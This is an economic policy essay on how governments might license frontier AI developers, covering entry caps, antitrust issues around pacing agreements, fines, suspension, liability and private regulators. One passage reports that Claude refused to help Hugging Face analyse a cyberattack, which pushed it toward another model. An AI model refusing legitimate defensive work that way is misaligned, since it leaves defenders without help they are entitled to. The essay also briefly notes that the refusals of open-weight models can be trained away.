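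Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, accepts that having more developers may make theft or loss of control more likely, and mentions an allegation that the Biden administration considered keeping their number low. He still opposes relying on a few "responsible" stewards, because he regards stagnation and capture as near certain in a closed market. One of his examples is the American telegraph monopoly Western Union, which in 1883 charged 38 cents to send ten words when sending twenty cost 25 cents in England. But the British Post Office had run the inland telegraph as a state monopoly since 1870, so the comparison shows that Western Union overcharged without showing that competition would have lowered its prices.

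A better argument against a cap is that governments can't tell in advance which developers will be good. A cap set at the start of 2023 would have shut out xAI, which didn't exist yet but had a model in the top three by the following year. A cap also makes licences hard to revoke, because if there are only two licensees, revoking one's licence creates a monopoly. The American Conservative warns that government dependence on AI suppliers could make the current developers "too big to fail", and a cap would speed that up.

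Scarce licences also become expensive. New York limited the number of its taxis for decades, and by 2014 the right to operate one sold for about $1 million. The high price did not make the taxis better, and it gave every owner a reason to oppose new licences.

### Bidding for the market

If one developer could serve everyone most cheaply, a cap of one would avoid all duplication, and the remaining problem would be the price it charged. Harold Demsetz offered a solution in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). According to Econlib's account of a summary by the economist Paul Joskow, Demsetz saw that companies can compete for a market even when they can't sensibly compete within it.

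In franchise bidding, the government describes the service it wants, companies bid the price at which they would supply it, and the lowest bidder gets the exclusive right for a set period. If several companies could serve the whole market at an average cost of $3 a unit, the winning bid should be close to $3, and no official has to work out anyone's costs. This requires enough bidders to prevent collusion, all with access to the necessary inputs. Frontier AI may not meet either condition, because there are about four leading developers and some of them rent chips from companies that also compete with them.

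Oliver Williamson set out the main objections in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976), using the example of cable television in Oakland, California. The lowest bidder won the franchise, then fell behind schedule and went over budget. The city relaxed the terms because finding another operator would have meant more delay. The original contract could not cover everything that happened later. A ten-year contract for AI services signed in early 2024 would have specified a good chatbot but not agents that work unsupervised for a day, so the parties would have spent most of the decade renegotiating.

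Renegotiation favours the company. *Competition for the Market*, from the Regulation Body of Knowledge, attributes this to regulators who know less than the operator and monitor it weakly. Firms with market power are especially able to exploit these weaknesses. More frequent bidding may help, but the contract then needs detailed terms for renewal and for handing over assets.

Renewal also creates bad incentives. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009) describes a hypothetical company with a 30-year contract to run an African water system. The company stops looking after the pipes if it expects to lose the contract, but can let the service deteriorate if it expects renewal.

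Challengers are also at a disadvantage when a licence comes up for renewal. A developer that has already trained its model is better off winning at any price above the $2 it costs to serve a unit, while an otherwise identical challenger needs $3 because it must also recover the cost of training. The incumbent can win at $2.99 and make almost $5 billion over its serving costs. The government could remove this advantage by requiring the incumbent to hand over its model, but somebody would have to value the model, each transfer would risk theft, and the engineers who understand the model could not be forced to move.

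Frontier AI suits bidding better than water does in one respect. A model loses most of its value within a year or two, so the incumbent soon has to pay for training again. But the incumbent's staff and their unpublished methods give it a longer-lasting advantage. Bidding makes more sense for a defined job, such as running a public AI service for hospitals for two years, than for the right to train at the frontier.

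A certificate of need limits entry without fixing the number of licences. Many American states require a hospital to show that the area needs a new building or scanner before it can add one. New York passed the first such law in 1964, and in 1974 Congress pushed the other states to follow, hoping to stop hospitals from duplicating expensive equipment and passing the bill to insurers. Congress dropped the policy in the 1980s after it did little to control costs, but most states kept some version of it. Existing hospitals can often object to an application. In an AI version, OpenAI could tell officials that the country had enough frontier models, and the applicant would have to prove demand for a model it had not built.

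### What compliance costs an entrant

Open licensing can also keep companies out if meeting the standard is expensive. Suppose the paperwork, security and outside testing cost $50 million a year, whatever the company's size. That is 0.25% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. A start-up without revenue has to compare the $50 million with its spending. The requirement would add 2.5% to the cost of a $2 billion training run, which would hardly affect the decision to enter, but 10% to the cost of a fast follower's $500 million run.

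Lawmakers usually protect smaller companies with a threshold. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework from Anthropic that covers only developers that train with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A threshold moves the barrier to a later stage of a company's growth. If the threshold depended only on revenue, a company whose sales rose from $499 million to $501 million would earn $2 million more but have to pay $50 million for crossing it.

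Duties that increase gradually avoid the jump. The table compares a flat cost with a $500 million revenue threshold and with a graded charge of $2 million plus 1% of revenue above $500 million, up to a maximum of $50 million:

| Annual revenue | Flat $50 million | $50 million from a $500 million threshold | Graded charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $400 million | 12.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| $500 million | 10% | 10% | 0.4% |
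| $2 billion | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.85% |
| $20 billion | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

A regulator can grade a charge this way, but the danger doesn't shrink with revenue. If it takes $50 million to protect a model's weights and test the model properly, a start-up that does $2 million of work has left most of it undone. It would be better to hold every company to the same safety requirements and have those with more revenue pay more of the bill. A levy of 0.5% on leading developers with combined revenue of $60 billion would raise $300 million, enough to pay for four leaders and two entrants at $50 million each. Incumbents would object to financing their challengers, and a regulator that relied on their money might listen to them too closely.

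Delay can cost more than the fees. If a start-up has raised $2 billion from investors who expect 20% a year, a six-month wait for approval costs them about $200 million, four times the annual compliance bill. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* warns about a shortage of assessors for this reason, comparing it to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly study of the assessor market's capacity and entry barriers, which would reveal a shortage but wouldn't increase the number of assessors.

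Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz raise a similar concern in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (2025), arguing that without start-ups, "large, deep-pocketed incumbents will control the market". Their firm also has a financial interest in the rules, since it invests in start-ups and would gain from light regulation.

Safety demands can also make entry easier. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and an entrant that train on data labelled for two partly conflicting goals, performance and safety. The established company attracts more attention, so it must meet a stricter safety limit to avoid reputational damage, and meeting that limit lowers its model's performance. Even if the established company has unlimited data, the entrant needs only a finite amount to match that performance.

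A simplified example shows why. Suppose the error in a model's answers is 1/√n after training on n examples. With a million examples the incumbent's error is 0.1%, but its safety training raises this to 1%. An entrant that does no safety training reaches 1% with 10,000 examples, a hundredth of the data. The exact numbers won't carry over to language models, because the mathematical model uses linear regression, a much simpler method. The entrant's advantage also depends on being less safe than the incumbent, so it would vanish if every company had to meet the same standard to get a licence. If small companies were exempt, society would be accepting more risk in exchange for easier entry.

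### The case for licensing, and how it goes wrong

Hayne Leland gave the standard economic defence of licensing in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). When buyers can't judge quality, they pay every seller the same price, based on average quality. Good sellers can't cover their higher costs at that price, so they leave and average quality falls.

Suppose three developers can each sell a billion units. The worst model is worth $2 a unit to buyers, the middle one $6 and the best $10. The models cost $1, $5 and $7 a unit to supply. Buyers can't tell the models apart, so they offer the average value, $6. That is less than the best model costs to supply, so its developer leaves. The average value of the other two is $4, so the middle developer leaves as well. Only the worst model remains, and the market produces a total gain of $1 billion.

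If a licence requires at least the middle model's quality, buyers know that the worst model has gone, so they pay $8 and the other two developers both stay. The total gain is then $4 billion. But if the best developer writes the standard, it would set the minimum at its own level, charge $10 and make $3 a unit instead of $1. The total gain would fall to $3 billion. Leland warned that professions that set their own standards may set them too high, for the same reason.

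His defence covers only what buyers can't check for themselves, such as how well a developer guards their data. Licensing to prevent harm to people other than buyers needs a separate justification.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and that regulatory capture is the usual result. He saw control over entry as one of the things industries want most from regulators. For example, the board regulating American airlines had not allowed in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

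The imbalance arises because each developer has far more at stake than each customer. If a rule brings four developers $2 billion a year each and costs 200 million customers $50 each, customers lose $10 billion and developers gain $8 billion. Each developer can justify a large lobbying office, but hardly any customer would spend a day opposing the rule to save $50. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) notes that companies and other groups reported spending $5.3 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, and infers that they were not paying for fewer rules.

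An incumbent's support for a rule doesn't prove capture, though. The National offers an innocent explanation, that a developer may believe the risks are serious but not want to be the only one to show restraint. A sincere developer and a cynical one could therefore ask for the same law. The rule's details are better evidence, especially whether newcomers would face heavier burdens than incumbents and who would write the standard.

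### The dispute over pacing the frontier

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

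The legal difficulty comes from the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute. A Lawfare article explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others by weighing their benefits and harms to competition. An agreement to improve products more slowly could fall into either category. A second Lawfare article argues for clearer legal protection, saying that "real and perceived antitrust uncertainty chills safety collaboration". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that existing protections for joint research cover such agreements only partly.

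Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, not leaked documents, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the risk, and OpenAI's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint may show that the executives agree with one another, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that the executives committed to act together.

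Critics came from both parties. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said the companies were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", though he didn't name Anthropic. Lina Khan, who led the commission under President Biden, wrote that Amodei "has proposed letting the artificial intelligence companies police themselves". She thinks it would be a mistake to give control to the same companies whose pace had caused the problem. She would use existing liability and consumer law, and wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

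Khan's objection to an exemption is stronger than her description of the plan. Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer, and The American Conservative, which opposes him, quotes his view that regulation covering all of them would be the most effective way to set the pace. In November Amodei outlined legislation with independent audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Il Foglio makes the sharper criticism that a company that accepts evaluators voluntarily gains an advantage when the state imposes them on less prepared rivals. That is possible, but Anthropic's thresholds exempt most newcomers, so the burden would fall mainly on companies of roughly its own size.

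The cartel charge is stronger when applied to spending. Suppose four developers each spend $10 billion a year on research because each fears falling behind. If they all agree to spend $7 billion, they save $12 billion a year between them without losing customers to one another. The American Conservative suspects that this saving is what attracts companies that are losing money. But the same agreement could also make them safer, because a developer that spent longer on testing would be less likely to lose business to a rival. To tell the two motives apart, a regulator could look at where the $12 billion went. If safety research didn't grow and prices rose, the agreement would look much like an ordinary cartel.

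American courts are wary of safety as an excuse for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against competing on price, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. One antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case to oppose weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as advance opinions on specific plans.

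Guidance is enough for much of the cooperation that the developers want. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement that companies may normally share technical information about cyberattacks, but notes that the statement doesn't settle whether they may coordinate on capabilities or release dates. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* describes a similar Senate proposal, which would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Lawmakers have reportedly added it to the annual defence bill.

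A licence would be a better way to slow development than an antitrust exemption. Companies that obey a pace set by law have not made an agreement with one another. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1986 when it upheld rent ceilings imposed by the city of Berkeley, although landlords could not legally have agreed on those rents themselves. Officials would also have to give reasons, which a court could review. The risk of capture would remain, since the same four developers would lobby over the limit on pace. But outsiders such as Cohere would have a chance to object to a public rule before it took effect.

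### Competitors without a licence

Licensing protected New York's taxi owners from new taxis but not from Uber, and the value of their licences collapsed within a few years. Licensed AI developers would also face at least three kinds of unlicensed competitor: foreign companies, open-weight models, and developers behind the frontier that are too small for the law to cover.

The government can't license a training run in Beijing, but it can require a licence to sell the resulting model at home, as countries do with foreign airlines that want to land. China would probably see that as protectionism. The state-run Global Times has already accused Amodei of using "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" to hold China back, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Applying identical tests to domestic and foreign models would weaken the accusation.

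A sales licence doesn't stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model. Just Security explains that a developer can watch for misuse of a closed model, but users can run an open one unmonitored and cheaply train away its refusals. It also cites testimony from the head of an industry group that copying through distillation has helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6. A regulator could require cloud companies to check the open models they host for large numbers of customers, but that would miss a group running a model on its own machines.

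Open models also have defensive uses. The American Conservative recounts that after the July attack, Hugging Face couldn't get Claude to help analyse it because Claude restricts cybersecurity requests, so it used GLM, a Chinese open model. If licensing made every permitted model this restricted, the victims of an attack could be worse equipped than the attackers. Licences should therefore require developers to give verified defenders access to capabilities that they withhold from the public.

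Strict rules for licensees could push customers towards riskier suppliers. Suppose each unit of AI use does 20 cents of harm to outsiders. Licensing cuts this to 10 cents for customers who stay with licensed developers, but others switch to unlicensed models that do 40 cents of harm per unit. Total harm falls as long as less than a third of use switches. This calculation treats all customers alike, but people who intend to cause harm would be the most eager to switch. Licensing would do the most good against dangers that only the newest models create, and its benefit would shrink as unlicensed models caught up.

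Followers below the threshold are easier to regulate because the leaders' models have already been tested. If a licensed developer's tests show that models at a certain level can break into well-defended computers, the regulator knows what to test for in any later model that performs as well. It could buy an ordinary account, run the same tests, and require a licence from any company whose model reaches that level, even if training was cheap. A follower would have to take precautions against the danger without paying for the research that discovered it.

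### What to ask of an applicant

The regulator can reasonably ask about ownership. It should know who can give the applicant orders, including a foreign government, and which shareholders also sell it computing power. Banning foreign or corporate investors would go too far, since newcomers need capital from somewhere. It would be enough to refuse owners who won't identify themselves and to deny investors access to the model's weights unless they have passed a security check.

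The security condition must be the same for a start-up as for a leader if their models are equally capable, because a thief would gain the same capabilities from either. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes a narrower approach based on Pentagon purchasing. Companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million would have to report on staff vetting, access controls and protection against theft, and recertify every 90 days. The bill covers companies that spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years and companies that use their models, so a small contractor could have to report on the protection of weights it doesn't hold.

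A frontier licence could make security cheaper by letting an entrant train in a data centre that the regulator has already inspected. The entrant would not have to build a secure data centre of its own, but it would still have to vet its staff and control access to its model.

Financial conditions can easily end up limiting the number of licensees. If each applicant had to show that it could pay for a $50 billion disaster, only a few very large companies could apply. A more modest condition would require enough money to guard the model and shut it down safely if the business failed. If that costs $50 million a year, a two-year reserve would be $100 million. Incumbents should have to meet the condition too, because a large company isn't necessarily financially strong. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, for example, are nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments.

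The regulator should publish these conditions, decide on applications within a fixed time and give reasons that a court can review. Existing licensees could submit evidence about an applicant's security, but not about whether the market needs another licensee.

### Separation as an alternative to limiting entry

A government worried about concentration could change the ownership of AI companies rather than the number of developers. Khan wants Congress to consider breaking up the AI giants, because a company that controls a critical technology along with "its inputs and its distribution" has conflicts of interest. For frontier training, separating cloud companies from developers would matter most.

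Suppose a cloud company supplies its own AI division with computing power for $1 billion and charges an outside developer $1.5 billion for the same amount. The outsider pays $500 million more, which is ten times the compliance cost in the earlier example. If the law forced the cloud company to sell its AI division, it would no longer gain from putting the outsider at a disadvantage. But it might still charge both developers $1.5 billion, because it would keep its market power over chips and data centres.

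The best-known precedent is the break-up of AT&T in 1984. AT&T had owned most of America's local telephone networks, which its long-distance rivals needed to reach their customers. After it gave up the local networks, its share of long-distance calls fell from about 90% to less than half by the late 1990s. Separation did not remove the need for supervision, because regulators had to keep enforcing equal access throughout.

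Separation would cost more in AI than this comparison suggests. Google saves money by designing its chips and models together, and would lose some of those savings. Amazon and Google have also financed Anthropic, one of the newcomers whose models overtook Google's. A ban on cloud companies owning stakes in developers could have prevented one of the best examples of successful entry. Banning only controlling stakes, and requiring equal access to computing power, would keep most of this investment available.

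Neither separation nor equal access would make a model safer, and more entrants would mean more places where something could go wrong. That is a reason to pair easier entry with a strict security condition for everyone. Limiting the number of licences would be justified only if inspectors could not keep up with applicants. In that case, a temporary queue would be better than a permanent cap, provided that incumbents' new training runs also had to wait in it.

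## Which rewards and penalties would make licensees invest in quality and safety?

A developer will reliably meet a strict security condition only if breaking it would cost more than complying. Fines can change these costs, and so can the rules on who pays for the security work.

### Who bears the extra cost?

The power of an incentive scheme is the share of any extra cost that the regulated firm bears. In Cowan's formula for price caps, that share is 1 − b. It ranges from zero under a cost-plus contract, which repays whatever the firm spends, to 100% under a fixed price. Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Final Determinations UKPN Annex* (2022) set the share at 50% for UK Power Networks, a British electricity distributor, and Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-ED2 Final Determinations* gives a range of 49.3% to 50% across the industry.

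A fixed price has to be high enough to keep an inefficient firm in business, which leaves an efficient one with a large profit. In 1986 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed that a regulator should offer a menu of contracts if it can see a firm's costs but not how hard the managers tried to cut them. The most efficient firm chooses a fixed price, and the others choose contracts that repay part of their costs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), which explains the work behind Tirole's Nobel Prize, notes that under certain assumptions, offering just two contracts, cost-plus and a fixed price, achieves at least three-quarters of the benefit of the full menu.

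Strong incentives to cut costs can endanger quality, because a firm can save money by lowering quality. Laffont and Tirole found that the danger depends on when buyers discover the quality. If they can judge it before they buy, as with the speed of a chatbot's answers, the regulator can reward the firm for higher sales and still give it strong reasons to cut costs. If they discover it only afterwards, an impatient manager can cut quality now and lose sales only later. If the regulator can't verify the quality either, its only tool is the cost-sharing rule, and the more it cares about quality, the more of the firm's costs it should repay.

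Safety for outsiders is even harder to encourage, because the people harmed are not customers. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, for example, the patients' injuries may never reduce the model's sales. The case for sharing the cost of safety work is therefore stronger than it is for ordinary hidden quality. It also applies without a price control, since a developer that sets its own prices already keeps every dollar it saves on safety.

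Suppose a safety measure costs $200 million and would save the developer $120 million in lost business. The developer won't buy it at full cost, but will if the government reimburses half. If the government reimbursed everything, the developer would also buy measures that did no good. Cost sharing works best for purchases with an outside supplier and a clear purpose, such as hiring a security firm to test whether it can reach a model's weights. It works badly for in-house research, because a developer can relabel other research as safety work.

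### Paying for measured quality

Where a regulator can measure quality, it can attach money to it. Britain's energy regulator raises or lowers what each electricity distributor may collect according to its results. Ofgem's *Annual report* (2026) gives these totals for the first two years of the current price control, in 2020–21 prices:

| What Ofgem measured | Rewards minus penalties |
| --- | --- |
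| Power cuts | −£50.89 million |
| Speed of small new connections | +£14.76 million |
| Service on large new connections | −£0.74 million |
| Customer satisfaction | +£15.60 million |
| Handling of complaints | −£4.50 million |
| Help for vulnerable customers | +£25.07 million |
| Managing the flow of power on local networks | +£58.09 million |
| Total | +£57.39 million |

The electricity distribution companies lost £50.89 million for missing their targets on power cuts, but still earned more in rewards than they lost in penalties. National Grid's distribution business lost £14.0 million on power cuts and gained £20.9 million for managing its network, and its net reward overall was £13.8 million. An AI licence that added rewards and penalties together in this way would let a developer offset penalties for weak security with rewards for fast answers.

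Northern Powergrid shows how a cost incentive can outweigh a quality penalty. It spent £137 million less than its allowance over the two years, and at a 50% share it would keep roughly £68 million of that. Its net penalty for poor service was £17.1 million. The company forecasts that it will spend the full allowance by the end of the five years, which would remove the gain, and Ofgem doesn't blame its power cuts on underspending. But an AI developer that could keep four times as much from underspending as it lost in penalties would have little financial reason to avoid them.

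It is hard to tell how much the payments change behaviour. One region in southern England scored 7.14 for large connections against a target of 7.41, and its owner paid a £0.74 million penalty. The region scored 7.92 the next year, which Ofgem takes as a sign that the incentive works. But the industry average also rose, from 8.52 to 8.72, even though no other company had paid a penalty. On three environmental measures with no financial reward or penalty, 12 of the 14 distributors missed at least one target. The distributors had set those targets themselves, so the results are only loosely comparable with those on the paid measures.

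Ofgem's table has no row for safety. Each distributor sets its own safety targets, and no payment depends on them. Paying for low accident figures would give managers a reason to discourage reporting. After National Grid's distribution business retrained 6,100 staff, reports of near misses rose fivefold, while its rate of injuries causing lost working time stayed above target. If revenue had depended on a low number of reports, the business would have lost money for that increase. An AI regulator should therefore pay for prompt reports and for good results in tests that it runs itself, never for a low number of incidents.

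The sums also have to be large enough to influence licensees' decisions. In Australia, AER's *Attachment 7* (2025) proposes that a distributor could gain or lose up to 5% of its annual revenue based on its reliability and customer service. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 5% would be $1 billion. But a developer that sets its own prices has no permitted revenue for the regulator to adjust, so the regulator could instead collect 1% of every licensee's revenue and return it according to results. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay in $200 million and get all of it back if it met a fixed standard. Dividing the money by rank would be a mistake, because each developer would gain from its rivals' failures and have less reason to share safety research with them.

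### The arithmetic of fines

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft bill with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Suppose a developer skips the $200 million safety measure for 100 days, and the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out. The fine is $100 million, so the expected fine is $50 million, and the developer saves $150 million on average by breaking the rule. To deter it, the fine must satisfy:

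fine > saving from breaking the rule ÷ chance of detection

If a licensee saves $200 million by breaking a rule and has a 50% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $400 million to deter the violation. A fine of $1 million a day would exceed that amount only if the violation lasted more than 400 days.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to deter a $200 million saving |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | More than $222 million |
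| 50% | More than $400 million |
| 25% | More than $800 million |
| 10% | More than $2 billion |

These figures include only the cost of the measure. If skipping it also let the licensee release a model a month earlier and earn an extra $300 million in profit, the fine at 50% detection would have to exceed $1 billion. Because the fine applies "per violation", a regulator might be able to raise it by treating each of ten neglected safeguards as a separate violation, which would make the fine for 100 days $1 billion instead of $100 million. But a penalty that depends so heavily on how violations are counted is likely to lead to years of litigation.

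A fine set as a share of revenue adjusts more easily to the size of the company. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is $300 million, which is enough to deter a violation that saves $200 million. The same rule would not deter a well-funded start-up with no sales, which would face a maximum of €15 million. It would be better to base the fine on revenue or research spending, whichever is larger.

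Better detection can replace part of the fine. If more inspections and protection for whistleblowers raised the chance of detection from 50% to 80%, the necessary fine would fall from $400 million to $250 million. Requiring approval before release goes further, because the developer can't lawfully sell the model until it has shown that the model meets the conditions. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on aircraft certification, would require one approval before training and another before deployment. It names unsanctioned use, for instance inside the company, as one of the main difficulties. Fines would still matter there, because a developer can profit from a model without releasing it.

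### Is the threat to suspend a licence credible?

Suspension costs a large developer far more than a daily fine. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $77 million a day after the cost of serving customers. With a 50% chance of detection, a six-day suspension would be enough to make the expected loss larger than the $200 million saving.

Permanent loss of the licence would take away the developer's whole franchise value, but the threat works only if the developer believes the government might carry it out. If the business is worth $5 billion in future profit and detection is 50% likely, the threat outweighs a $200 million saving only if the chance that the government follows through is above 8%. For a business worth $500 billion, the chance would need to be above only 0.08%, but a government would be very unlikely to close a company of that size over a missed test, and the company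 would know it.

Revoking one of four leading licences could suddenly cut off service to hospitals, banks and government departments, and would leave the market more concentrated. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are some evidence of how the government behaves under this pressure. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says that the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. The government was willing to interrupt service, though not for long, and nobody outside the talks could see what the companies had done to end the restrictions.

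A regulator that licenses training can halt a developer's next training run while letting it keep serving its existing models. Customers would lose nothing at first, but the developer would lose part of its lead. A 60-day halt, for example, would use up a third of a six-month lead. For most violations, the threat of a halt is therefore more credible than the threat of revocation, although a halt would not help if the danger came from a model already in use.

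In the worst cases, the law should allow someone else to run the service. When Railtrack ran out of money in 2001, the British government had a court put it into administration, and the trains kept running under the administrators. Cloud companies already resell some frontier models, so an administrator could keep a safe older model available while the developer lost control of the business. The law would also have to deal with contracts that make a developer pay for computing power even if it stops using it. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues for a power to pause training or deployment that no such contract can override. Without that power, a long suspension might bankrupt the developer, and officials would be even less willing to order one.

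### Liability, and what happens when the money runs out

Liability makes a company pay after it has caused harm, whereas regulation sets rules it must follow beforehand. Steven Shavell, a legal economist, compared them in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability does better when companies know more than officials about the risks of their work, because each can then choose its own precautions. It also costs less to administer, because courts act only when harm occurs. Regulation does better when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or when it might escape a lawsuit because victims can't trace the harm to it or the harm appears years later.

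Frontier AI developers know far more than officials about their own models, which makes regulation harder. But liability may not deter them enough, because a disaster could cost more than any of them owns, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Shavell concluded that when neither regulation nor liability works well alone, a government should generally use both.

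Suppose a $200 million safety measure lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $500 million of harm on average, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy it. A developer with $10 billion in assets could lose only those assets, so the measure would save it an average of $100 million, which is less than the measure costs, and it wouldn't buy it. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the saving would fall to $50 million. In this example, liability leads to too little protection even if every court applies the law correctly.

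Compulsory insurance can close part of the gap. An insurer covering the full $50 billion would save $500 million on average if the developer took the precaution, so it could offer a discount larger than the precaution's cost. But that requires an insurer willing to take on $50 billion of a risk that nobody has experience pricing. With $10 billion of cover, the discount would be at most about $100 million. The insurer must also be able to check that the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and insurance removes what little incentive the developer had.

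American nuclear plants share liability for large accidents. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and after a larger accident every reactor owner would contribute to a second fund of roughly $16 billion, which gives owners a reason to care about one another's safety. If four AI developers each owed $2.5 billion after a disaster at any of them, they would probably want strict inspections, but they might also use the shared risk as an argument against admitting newcomers. The nuclear law also caps the industry's total liability, which critics regard as a hidden subsidy.

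A bond ensures that at least some money is available to pay a penalty. A developer might deposit $1 billion with the regulator and lose it for a serious breach. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss from a breach is $500 million, even if the company has nothing else to seize. If the deposit earns 4% and investors expect 10%, it costs the developer $60 million a year. That is affordable for a leading developer but a heavy burden for a start-up, so the bond should be large only for breaches that a company could not otherwise pay for.

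All of these tools rest on the assumption that money can make up for the harm. The article in Common Dreams points out that it can't after a catastrophe, and asks for a licence with testing before deployment as well as insurance and compensation funds. It would also make executives personally liable if they certified a model as safe without due care, and bar insurers and employers from paying on their behalf. Executives would then have their own wealth at stake even if the company were insolvent. They might respond by delegating the signature to somebody junior, so the law would have to name the position that signs.

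Instead of penalizing carelessness, the government could subsidize precautions. If it paid half of the $200 million cost, the developer would pay $100 million, which equals what the developer saves by protecting its $10 billion in assets. A slightly larger subsidy, or a small expected fine alongside this one, would then be enough to make the precautions worthwhile for the developer. As in Tsoy's results, the drawback is the use of public money. Some of it would pay for precautions that developers would have taken anyway.

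### Rewards that cost no public money

A regulator can reward good conduct with things that developers value, such as time and certainty. Faster approval is probably the most valuable reward. If each month of earlier release is worth $200 million to a developer, cutting its wait from 90 days to 30 is worth about $400 million, twice the cost of the safety measure.

Since 2007, a company that wins US approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease has received a voucher, which it may sell, for faster review of another drug. In 2014 Knight Therapeutics earned one for miltefosine and sold it for $125 million. Other countries had already used miltefosine for years, so the reward paid more for paperwork than for new research. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by rewarding a developer for publishing a safety method that it already used.

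| Reward | How a developer could game it | A safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster approval | Submit a tame model, then add the risky features in an update | Shorten the queue but keep every test, and retest major updates |
| Longer licence | Behave well before renewal and relax afterwards | Add one year for each good year, so there is always something to lose |
| Fewer routine inspections | Hide incidents to keep a clean record | Keep unannounced inspections, and count hidden incidents more heavily than reported ones |
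| Public safety rating | Prepare for the published criteria and neglect the rest | Change some of the tests each year |

Fewer inspections are the least attractive of these, because they weaken the penalties. If the chance of detection fell from 50% to 25%, the fine needed to deter a licensee from making the $200 million saving would double. The US workplace safety agency runs a scheme that exempts sites with good safety programmes from routine inspections. In 2009, congressional auditors found that some sites had stayed in the scheme after fatal accidents.

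Faster review is risky if officials have to cut tests to meet a deadline. The American drug law of 1938 gave officials only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. Rewards for a good record would also favour incumbents, since entrants have no record. Newcomers should therefore get the faster queue if their model passes the early tests.

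### Who checks the checkers?

Every penalty and reward so far depends on somebody noticing what a developer has done. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments leave most of this monitoring to licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make biological weapons. Private regulators would develop the tests and compete on cost and convenience for the business of developers, who would have to hire one but could choose which. The government would check that each regulator achieved the required outcome and revoke the licences of those that didn't.

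Private regulators are attractive because they could profit from inventing better tests and could pay engineers more than a government can. They would also have more power than the independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act, because they could write requirements and collect fines. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers, but the article gives the main objections to its proposal at length.

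The market may be too small for private regulators to compete. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three developers could hardly support several regulators. With four developers, two regulators might have two clients each. If all clients paid the same fee, offending one would put half of a regulator's income at risk, compared with 5% for a regulator with 20 clients.

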